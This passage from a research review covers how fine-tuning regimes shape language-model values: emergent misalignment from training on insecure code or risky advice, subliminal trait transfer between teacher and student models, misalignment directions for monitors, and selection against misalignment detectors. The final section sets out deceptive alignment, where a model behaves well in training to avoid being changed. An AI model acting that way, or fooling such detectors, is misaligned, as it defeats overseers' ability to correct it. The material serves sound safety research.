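A penalty of 10 brought the two models closer while barely reducing accuracy. But on SST-2, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the distance almost fivefold and left the divergence unchanged. Small weight changes are evidently not enough to make a model linear, and a developer who checked only the distance would have thought the model with λ = 1 was much lazier.

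Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to forecast results before training. From 32 training examples, they computed a condition number, roughly the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A large ratio means the model learns some patterns far more slowly than others. They tuned the same weights on four tasks, with condition numbers of about 2,320, 451, 39 and 10. As predicted, accuracy rose as the condition number fell, from 73.3 to 83.6, 88.2 and 89.5 per cent. Computing the kernel for the slowest task took about 4 minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

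Within a single task, the number was much less useful for choosing which weights to tune. On CoLA it ranged from 2,320 to 11,618 across four choices of weights, while accuracy stayed between 73.2 and 73.4 per cent. It also forecasts only how hard a task will be, so it can't be used to predict which of two tendencies a model would learn.

### A kernel that moves within a narrow cone

Fine-tuning continues the training of a network that has already stabilized, and researchers had suggested that late training in general is close to lazy. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, tested this in small image classifiers trained from scratch by comparing the tangent kernel at a reference step with the kernel at later steps. After about the first 2,000 steps, the distance from any reference kernel rose for a while and then levelled off. The kernel kept changing,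 but within a narrow range of directions, which they call a cone.

Kernel movement inside the cone still improved test accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a network normally up to some step, then switched to its straight-line approximation and trained that until step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, even when the kernel had already entered the cone. A network whose kernel looks almost settled can therefore still be learning in ways that full linearization would miss.

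How far this applies to fine-tuning is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues also report a network whose kernel never settled into a cone. They note an earlier finding that linearizing a network late in training works about as well as ordinary training with a small learning rate, which is what developers usually choose for fine-tuning. The group's longer paper, *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), links the start of the cone to the end of the chaotic phase, when tiny disturbances stop making runs diverge. Its experiments are on image classifiers too.

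Results from a larger language model look similar at first. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no reading questions. On average, no group of weights moved by more than about 1.1 per cent of its original size. They compared the similarities between inputs before and after training and found alignments of 0.95 to 0.99, and of 0.92 to 0.97 on science questions. Nearly all of the change came in the first of four passes through the data.

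An alignment of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. The similarities also came from the model's hidden states, not its gradients, so they cover only part of the tangent kernel. Crowded features can also inflate the alignment. If the similarities have a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.085, as Tomihari found in Pythia, two tables with unrelated variations around that mean would still have an alignment of about 0.98. With the wider spread in Qwen2.5-3B, the alignment would be about 0.80. Subtracting the mean before comparing the tables would remove this problem. Kowsher and Chen say that their measurements don't establish exact laziness, and they use the kernel theory as a guide to design.

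### Learning rate, training length and adapters

Developers don't set γ when they fine-tune, but the learning rate has a similar effect. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared runs at the same training loss, so that a run with a low learning rate couldn't look lazier just because it had learned less. At higher learning rates, the hidden features rotated further from the pretrained ones and the model lost more general ability.

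They traced the extra rotation at higher learning rates to individual steps. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the rotation in a step, but the loss falls by less than twice as much. If it falls by 1.5 times as much, for example, reaching the same loss takes a third more rotation. Most of the difference in rotation between learning rates arose early in fine-tuning.

The pretrained model also matters. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that this leaves the model at a point where the loss is more sharply curved. The same fine-tuning then makes the model forget more. A fine-tuning recipe might therefore be lazy for one pretrained model but not for another with similar abilities.

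Of these studies, this one uses training data closest to the kind that shapes values. But it measured general abilities and feature rotation, and did not test whether a kernel could have predicted the models' new behaviour. A low learning rate also doesn't guarantee laziness. It makes each step nearly linear, but the kernel can still drift over thousands of steps.

In one of the 14 tasks, the kernel classified news articles well, but fine-tuning with Adam on the same task didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have produced it, but that they chose a larger one because they were searching for the best accuracy. Developers who tune for performance may leave the lazy regime in the same way without noticing.

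Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight table W and adds a trainable product of two thin tables, BA. For a 768-by-768 table in RoBERTa-base, an adapter of rank 8 has 12,288 numbers to train instead of 589,824. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning by ordinary gradient descent is lazy, fine-tuning with adapters is lazy too, and has almost the same kernel when the rank is high enough. The kernels are similar because an adapter's initial gradient is a random projection of the full gradient, and such projections roughly preserve the inner products that make up the kernel.

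The theorem doesn't imply that other fine-tuning is lazy. Adapters could add some nonlinearity, because the change in the adapter's matrix product BA includes the product of the changes in B and A, which the linear approximation drops. No published study appears to have compared how lazy a recent language model's fine-tuning is with and without adapters on the same data.

### Reinforcement learning

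The largest difference found so far is between supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, and reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used public models from before and after each kind of training to measure how far the trained model's predictions were from those of its linear approximation.

| Starting model | Training | Divergence from the straight-line approximation |
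|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, maths and code | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, maths | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised, mixed data | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, code | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 0.052 |

They also measured the tangent kernel itself for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples. The kernel's entries hardly changed under reinforcement learning but changed much more under supervised training.

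These are the most direct measurements on recent models, but the comparison isn't controlled, because different groups trained the public models on different data and for different lengths of time. A small divergence is also ambiguous, because a model that reinforcement learning had barely changed would match its straight-line approximation whether or not the training was lazy. Measuring the share of the improvement that the approximation reproduces, as Malladi and colleagues did, would separate the two cases.

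Some features of reinforcement learning favour laziness. Developers typically use a small learning rate, limit the size of the gradient, and penalize the model for moving away from its starting predictions. Tomihari shows that the error in the first-order approximation of one update is of order η² times the squared size of the gradient, where η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate cuts the error to about a quarter.

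Long training on hard problems can make fine-tuning less lazy. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on maths problems that were difficult for it, and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the straight-line approximation began to fail. The model solved more of the problems it previously couldn't, but it got worse at easy ones.

They examined the cause by training a small network to classify handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then continuing with reinforcement learning. When the digit frequencies in the first stage were more uneven, the kernel at the start of reinforcement learning matched the rare digits' labels less well, and the network took longer to learn them. If the same holds for values, a short run of reinforcement learning would mostly strengthen tendencies that pretraining had made common, and strengthening a rare one would take a longer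 run that changes the model's features.

All these rewards were for correct answers. No published study appears to have made the same measurements for reinforcement learning on human preferences, which has more influence on what a model refuses or favours. Even with a fixed kernel, a forecaster would have to simulate the linearized model as it sampled its own responses, because the model, like the lazy agents in the grid world, helps determine its own training data.

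## How well a language model's values can be forecast before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose can change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated prompts (described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and it is the best-studied case of a model's values changing beyond its training data. The experiments measure values but do not set or measure the training regime.

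### Attempts to repeat the effect

Training on harmful advice has the same effect as training on insecure code, and often a stronger one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of risky financial advice. A user asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the answer recommends cryptocurrencies instead. After training a model on thousands of such examples, researchers ask it open questions on other subjects, such as what it would wish for. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

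The effect doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, using several seeds. They replicated the effect in GPT-4o but found it in only 2 of the 12 open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired each of eight open models with each of 13 datasets and found large differences in susceptibility, with no clear relation to model size. Deception rose fairly consistently, while other kinds of bad behaviour varied from model to model. Results from a small model therefore may not predict how a large one will respond.

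### Predicting which questions get bad answers

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden activity before fine-tuning predicts its answers afterwards. They ran each evaluation question through the original model and recorded the activity in its last layer. They measured how far that activity extended along each of 150 random directions and squared the results. They then fitted a linear formula to predict each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning from these 150 numbers, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting.

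| Fine-tuning data | Evaluation questions | Variation explained | Typical error, in points | Error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 everyday questions | 39–44% | 20–21 | 26 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 questions about harm | 46–52% | 16–18 | 24 |
| Insecure code | 320 questions about harm | 22–38% | 19–21 | 24 |

The ranges cover two versions of the original model, before and after instruction training, and two ways of summarizing the activity. The two versions predicted about equally well.

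Zhang and colleagues needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit their formula. A developer could therefore use it to predict the model's answers to new questions after scoring its answers to others, but not to decide whether to start the fine-tuning. A formula fitted to one fine-tuned model might work for the next, but they did not test that.

The percentages also describe variation between questions, not between runs. Suppose three questions score 50, 60 and 70 in one run and 80, 90 and 100 in another. A formula could explain all the variation within each run without explaining the 30-point gap between the runs. Starting activity can't explain such a gap between runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed, because both begin from the same model and their starting activity is identical.

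Li and colleagues found a predictor that doesn't need scores from the fine-tuned model. They averaged the original model's activity over all the training prompts, then measured how far each evaluation prompt was from that average:

distance = 1 − cos(activity on the prompt, average activity on the training prompts)

Researchers fine-tuned six models on one to three harmful datasets each, for a total of 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. These models had full fine-tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, so activity before training is informative with both methods.

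The correlation of −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and averaging removes much of the noise. If the rest of the variation were independent noise, a correlation of only about −0.23 across individual prompts would produce −0.73 across groups of 20, and distance would explain about 5 per cent of the variation between individual prompts. Li and colleagues also show results for each model's most predictive layer, although the pattern held across many layers.

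These methods may partly detect how much room a question leaves for a harmful answer. A request for financial advice, for example, leaves much more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. Li and colleagues found that open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data for the advice datasets, but not for insecure code. Distance still predicted harmful answers for insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

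Both sets of results fit the kernel account of fine-tuning, in which training on one prompt also changes the model's responses to similar prompts. But hidden activations are only one part of the tangent kernel, and neither group measured the rest.

### Predicting how much the model will change

A developer deciding whether to use a dataset needs to know how much it will change the model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict this without training. They averaged the model's hidden activity over the candidate data, added a multiple of that average to the model's activity on test questions, and read its answers. They tested the method on datasets that shift a model's favourite animal, leader or place without mentioning it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

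| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, one had the right direction but missed most of the change, and one had the wrong direction. A larger multiple didn't help for Reagan, because the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and kept the best result, so a developer who had to choose the multiple in advance might do worse.

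The method took about 450 seconds on the panda data, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. It could serve as a rough screen, but a forecast of 22 per cent is little use if the actual figure is 98.

The same study fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on secure and insecure code. The model's rate of unsafe responses rose from 40.8 to 45.4 per cent after insecure code and to 47.9 per cent after secure code. A developer who tested only the insecure code would have attributed the increase to its security flaws, although secure code also produced an increase.

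### Learning schedules and the final solution

Zhang and colleagues also looked for ways to train on the same harmful data without the broad damage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some in which the rate fell smoothly and others in which it repeatedly rose and fell. If training could reach distinct solutions, one run might fit the data as well as another but be better aligned.

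Researchers searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in scores. With only 24 questions, the gap was as large as 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more, it was between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the apparent difference came from using too few questions. Runs that fitted the harmful data more closely were generally more misaligned.

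At a given loss, the schedule barely affected the result of training. This is evidence of low path dependence, at least for one model, one dataset and low-rank adapters. But varying the schedule doesn't test the effect of the seed, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeats with different seeds.

### Sensitivity to superficial properties

A forecast can also fail if it is based only on the content of the training data and not on its format. Li and colleagues rewrote several datasets in a different format with the same content. In one, the original question asks what kind of music the model likes, and the answer is out-of-tune recorder solos. The rewritten version asks for a computer function that returns the model's favourite music, and the function returns the same answer. Across their comparisons, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format.

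Answer length can also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned the model. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round did misalign the model.

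The wording of the test matters too. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, making 200 versions of each, and averaged the harmfulness scores of 30 answers to each version. For a single question, these averages varied by 51 to 74 points across versions, depending on the model. Distance from the training data barely predicted these changes. A direction that they fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

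Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment themselves, so none of this shows that the effect is unreal. But a trial run on a small sample is reliable only if the sample matches the full dataset in format and length as well as content.

### Whether misaligned models share a direction

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses personas to explain why training a model on narrow harmful data can make it misaligned more broadly. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people, and narrow training can make a malicious persona more active. If every harmful dataset activated the same persona, a developer could watch for one internal pattern regardless of the training data.

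Earlier work supported this idea. Researchers computed a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model by subtracting its average activity on aligned answers from its average activity on misaligned ones. These directions were very similar for models trained on different kinds of bad advice, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data.

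| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
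| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The advice and chat datasets share a direction, but insecure code has a different one. Format explains much of the difference, since rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the similarity to 0.46. A monitor built from models trained on bad advice could therefore miss a model trained on bad code.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also found overlap in the models' components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. All three datasets contain advice, so this doesn't show that a model trained on code would use the same heads.

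Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to act evil. The instructed models also gave harmful answers, but on average the harm was almost unrelated to a prompt's distance from the training data. Fine-tuning therefore isn't the same as giving a model a general evil persona, although a persona could still be part of the explanation.

### Topic and task

The most systematic study of the training data is *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026). They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticizing and summarizing). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on bad answers and tested it on all 12.

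Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring is a greater risk as a sports tutor than as a summarizer of medical texts. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling the user directly what to do. Misalignment rates were also higher on prompts that a second language model rated as leaving more room for a coherent but harmful answer. A developer can obtain these ratings before any fine-tuning.

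Researchers trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language so that they could control its pretraining as well as its fine-tuning. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer, one of which they arbitrarily labelled "misaligned". Misalignment spread more widely across topics from tasks that the network had learned well. The share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining mattered mainly for hard tasks. Raising it from 32.5 to 100 per cent roughly doubled the spread to other topics on the hardest task, from about 7 to 15 per cent, while on the easiest task the spread stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. The same fine-tuning data can therefore have different effects on models with different pretraining.

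### How much the fine-tuning seed matters

Few of these studies show how much misalignment varies between fine-tuning seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used one seed for each of its 104 combinations, so its error bars reflect only variation from the choice of test questions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used three seeds but reports only their mean. Haseeb and Tahir trained one model per dataset.

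The misalignment rates were 26.8 per cent for the model trained on medical advice, 27.3 for sports and 34.5 for finance, each measured from 1,344 answers. The higher rate for finance could be due to the training seed rather than the data. If the rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs on identical data would differ by at least 7.7 points, the gap between medicine and finance, about 28 per cent of the time. Settling the matter would require more seeds, because more answers from the same three models wouldn't show how much the rate varies between seeds.

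The indirect evidence suggests a modest effect. In the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a pretrained model refused nearly the same requests whatever their safety-training seed. An informal comparison covered three runs of fine-tuning a Qwen model on bad medical advice, each with a different seed. Of the 200 internal features that changed most in each run, 158 were the same in all three. But only five of the ten features that seemed relevant to misalignment were among the 200 in every run.

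### Subliminal learning

The forecasts so far assume that the training data contains something harmful or at least informative, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's unrelated data, which is called *subliminal learning*. Tang and colleagues, for example, passed on animal preferences through lists of numbers. Misalignment can spread the same way, including through code and written reasoning.

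*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal 3.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 91.1 per cent after training on number lists from a teacher model biased towards cats, and 2.9 per cent after training on lists from an unbiased teacher.

An experiment with a small network makes it easier to see what is happening. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, but it has some extra outputs that nobody trains. These outputs change anyway, because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs. The student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, and never sees a digit or a label. When teacher and student started from the same weights, the student classified 75.2 per cent of real digits correctly. When they started from different weights, it got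 9.5 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

### The one-step argument

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by following one small training step for the teacher and one for the student. Li, Ying and colleagues express the argument in terms of tangent kernels. Let L be a loss that is lower when the trait is stronger, and let h be an output that the student will copy. Both models start at the weights θ₀, where the two quantities are coupled by

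c = ∇h · ∇L

If c is positive, a change in weights that lowers L tends to lower h too.

- The teacher takes a step of size η_T to lower L. This changes its output h by about −η_T c.
- The student now sees a gap of −η_T c between its own h and the teacher's. To close the gap, it takes a step of size η, which moves its weights by −η η_T c ∇h.
- That movement changes the student's own L by

ΔL ≈ −η η_T c²

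The square can't be negative, so to first order, copying h never weakens the trait in the student. It strengthens the trait whenever c isn't zero, even if h seems irrelevant.

If the student has a different seed from the teacher, its coupling is c_S and the teacher's is c_T, so the change becomes −η η_T c_S c_T. This ignores the difference between their starting outputs, which adds a further error. In the digit network, random starting weights make each coupling as likely to be positive as negative. With separate seeds, the product therefore has the wrong sign half the time, and the many small effects mostly cancel.

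The proof covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the result extends to later steps only if the way the network's outputs respond to its weights doesn't change much, which is close to the condition for lazy training. A teacher that moves further from its starting weights gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the digit experiment through many steps with 100 seeds. The student's steps were only weakly aligned with steps that would have improved its digit classification, but the small gains added up.

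Researchers disagree about which training methods allow the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found it only with low-rank adapters and adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Tang and colleagues later produced it in a much smaller model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, though they needed a far higher learning rate. So adapters and adaptive optimizers aren't necessary, at least in small models.

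### When the teacher and the data point in different directions

Because of subliminal learning, inspecting the training data isn't enough to forecast a model's values. Askin and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with misaligned teachers that started from the same model. For the everyday prompts, they removed any teacher answers that looked misaligned. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time, and the teachers averaged 83.3 per cent.

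| How the student learned | Misalignment after everyday prompts | Misalignment after maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities for every token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Even a student model that wrote all its own answers became misaligned. The maths problems passed on much less misalignment, although there were over six times as many of them.

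Another test varied the teacher independently of the model that wrote the training text. One Qwen3-14B teacher had learned to tutor badly in medicine, and another had learned to summarize sports badly. Students of the tutoring teacher gave misaligned answers about 52 per cent of the time, whichever of the two models had written the text. For students of the summarizing teacher, the rate was 13 to 16 per cent. The teacher determined where the misalignment appeared, and the choice of data affected how much of it the student acquired. A developer who knows which model supervised the training can therefore make a better forecast than one who has only read the data.

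### Why separate seeds are not interchangeable

Two pretrained models can give the same outputs on every test and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning data, because the effect of fine-tuning also depends on couplings within the model that the tests don't measure. If a developer fine-tunes one model and finds no side effects, that is weaker evidence than it seems that a model pretrained from a different seed would have none.

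The one-step argument suggests that fine-tuning seeds are a smaller problem. Runs with different seeds start from the same pretrained weights, and so with the same couplings, and differ mainly in the order of the data.

Different pretraining seeds only partly protect against subliminal learning. When Tang and colleagues used a teacher and student with different starting weights and data orders, the student still picked up the preference from the number lists in 19 per cent of runs. The typical increase in those runs was only 0.8 percentage points, far less than for identical models, but the largest was 61.1. Models trained on similar text presumably develop some of the same couplings, whatever their seeds. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its own text, transfer occurred whether or not the two models shared starting weights or data order, and identical models had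 no consistent advantage. Across a wider range of model sizes and families, transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

Tang and colleagues also found that some PolyPythia models released as having different starting weights had not been initialized with different seeds, so the team had to train new ones. Anyone who used the released models to measure the effect of starting weights would have found too much agreement between models.

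Forecasts may carry over better between stages of a single run. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still affect the finished model. A developer could therefore start measuring these directions in a model long before fine-tuning it, provided the measurements come from the same pretraining run.

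## Whether reproducibility or rich features help more in steering a model

A developer can steer a model's values by changing how it is trained or by editing the trained model. The first approach is to train cheap copies, check what values they learn, adjust the data or method, and use the best version for the expensive run. This is useful only if results are reproducible from one run to the next. The other approach is to change the internal features behind the model's choices. It requires features that a developer can find and adjust, which seems to favour feature learning.

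No published experiment appears to compare the two approaches directly. The evidence consists of arguments and tests of particular interventions. Each test either varies the training regime or measures something like a value, but not both.

### The case for each approach

Reproducibility reduces the number of training runs an experiment needs. If every agent trained with the old recipe runs past the moved coin and every agent trained with a new one fetches it, a few runs of each will show that the change works. But if the new recipe only raises the share of coin-seekers from 40 to 60 per cent, a developer needs about 100 runs of each recipe for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is practical for maze agents but not for large language models, so reproducibility is most valuable where runs are expensive.

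The main objection is that a goal can be reproducibly wrong. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes an image classifier trained on two kinds of object that differ in both colour and shape. When the colours are swapped, the network consistently goes by colour. Retraining it is no help to a developer who wanted it to go by shape. (Other networks are less consistent, as the maze agents that split between colour and shape show.)

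A defender of reproducibility can reply that a consistent fault is easy to study. The developer can reproduce it in a small copy, and a fix that works on several copies will probably work on the next run. But someone has to notice the fault first, and if the tests miss it, every model trained with the recipe will have it.

The case for rich features is that a developer can deal with each model individually. Suppose an agent has one internal feature for the coin and another for the end of the level. The developer could find out which one drives the agent's moves, then weaken it or strengthen the other. If the next seed produced an agent with a different goal, the developer could do the same for that agent. Lazy training wouldn't create a new coin feature for the developer to find.

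However, features found in one training run may be absent from the next. The developer would then have to inspect each model from scratch, and success with earlier models would be weaker evidence that the latest inspection had worked. A feature that suits the task also might not match anything a person would recognise.

Lazy networks can be steerable in another way, because a fixed kernel lets a developer predict the effect of new training data without identifying any of the model's features, as in the invented example about refusals.

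### Choosing among runs that differ

Disagreement between runs can be useful, because a developer can train several models, test them and keep one that passes. Suppose a test is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever goal the model has. If a share p of runs have the wanted goal, then among runs that pass, the share with the wanted goal is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Runs with the wanted goal | Chance that two runs agree | Average number of runs to get a pass | Passing runs with the wanted goal |
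|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.905 | 7.1 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 5.6 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.52 | 1.7 | 93% |
| 95% | 0.905 | 1.2 | 99% |

Reproducibility helps only when the runs agree on the wanted goal. The recipes in the top and bottom rows are equally reproducible, but a model that passes is three times as likely to have the wanted goal under the bottom one. The 60 per cent recipe is the least reproducible of the four, but it is far better than the 5 per cent recipe.

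MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses the 10 per cent case to compare selecting models with training them to pass. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, training may find a model that keeps the wrong goal and passes. The share of models with the wanted goal would probably stay near 10 per cent. If the developer trains as usual and discards the models that fail, the share rises to 50 per cent, because training has not pushed the models towards fooling the test.

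A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training and testing aren't cleanly separate. Almost any training objective correlates somewhat with good behaviour, so developers always train on some signs of alignment and hold others back for testing. Which signs to hold back depends partly on how much retraining the developer can do.

The table also assumes that runs are independent, both in their goals and in the test's errors. A reader of MacDermott's post doubted that the goals are independent, since alignment may be easy, so that many methods work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that half of all runs have the wanted goal and an 80 per cent chance that none do. The overall rate is still 10 per cent, but a developer who retrains until a model passes gets the wanted goal only 18 per cent of the time, instead of 50. If all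 runs are certain to share one goal, the figure is 10 per cent, and retraining achieves nothing. Selection works only if runs vary, so a developer with a very reproducible recipe can't use it to steer the model.

The same test error can also affect every run. Suppose 5 per cent of runs have the wanted goal, and the test has a 10 per cent chance of a blind spot that lets every model with the wrong goal pass, but otherwise catches them all. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will get the wanted goal about 90 per cent of the time, because without the blind spot only models with the wanted goal can pass. But a model that passes on the first attempt has the wanted goal only 32 per cent of the time, so a quick pass should make the developer suspicious.

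### When to check and when to intervene

Path dependence, the sensitivity of the final model to the details and order of training, affects both approaches. Suppose a developer can work out the goals of a half-trained model but not those of the finished model, which is more complex. If path dependence is high, the goals found halfway through will probably persist. The effects of an early intervention should persist too, and they may influence which concepts the model builds on later.

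The same sensitivity causes trouble when several developers use one recipe. Even if the first developer's model was safe, small differences in how others carry out the recipe could give their models different values. Tests of the models' abilities might not reveal this, since the 25 BERT models from the repeated pretraining runs had nearly equal accuracy but very different gender associations.

With low path dependence, by contrast, developers who follow similar recipes get similar models, so what one learns is useful to the rest. But late training may reorganize the model, which would make early checks out of date and undo early corrections.

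A small informal demonstration shows that the effect of an early intervention can last. Someone trained a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, to separate two classes of points, with a penalty on the size of the weights for about the first 100 steps. The network's boundary between the classes stayed different from the usual one for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended.

If consistency over time and consistency between runs vary separately, there are four cases:

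| | Runs agree | Runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Early tendencies last | Check one half-trained copy and correct the recipe | Check and correct each run early |
| Later training replaces early tendencies | Check a finished copy and correct the recipe | Check and correct every finished model |

The top left case takes the least work for a developer and the bottom right takes the most. Real training may fall into different cases for different traits.

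### Deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because it has some other goal and expects good behaviour to serve that goal later. For example, it might want to avoid being changed until it has more freedom to act. It would behave the same in training as a model with the intended goal, so the outcome depends on which kind of model training tends to produce. Hubinger argues that training is more likely to produce the deceptive one, whether path dependence is high or low.

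In Hubinger's argument for the high path dependence case, a model starts with rough goals, such as moving to the right, while it is still learning about the world. Eventually its goals lag behind its understanding of what its developers want. Training could close this gap by refining the goals until they are exactly right, or by making the model care about whatever its developers want. Hubinger expects both to take many small corrections, each improving performance less than the last. It may be simpler for training to turn the rough goals into long-term ones. The model could then work out that it should behave well for now, which would improve its performance at once, and further training would put little pressure on the goals to change.

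Under low path dependence, training is assumed to find the simplest solution regardless of the route it takes. A model that directly holds a complicated intended goal has to store all its details, while a deceptive model can store any simple long-term goal and infer those details from knowledge it needs anyway. Deceptive reasoning takes extra computation, which is a disadvantage if training favours fast solutions. But Hubinger expects developers to give up speed for simplicity, because simple solutions generalize better.

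If this is right, agreement between runs is not reassuring, since every run might produce a deceptive model. Inspecting a model's features would help most early in training, before the model has any reason to hide its goals. Hubinger warns against relying on later correction, because training a model after catching it deceiving may only teach it to deceive more carefully.

Selection could still work if aligned models aren't too rare. Hubinger measures their rarity in bits, where each bit doubles the odds against an aligned model, and contrasts 10 bits with 10,000. At 10 bits, deceptive runs outnumber aligned ones by 1,024 to 1. Passing a test that is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 9, so a model that passed four independent tests of this kind would have about an 86 per cent chance of being aligned. Finding a model that passed all four would take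 about 1,350 runs on average. At 10,000 bits, no feasible number of runs would be enough.

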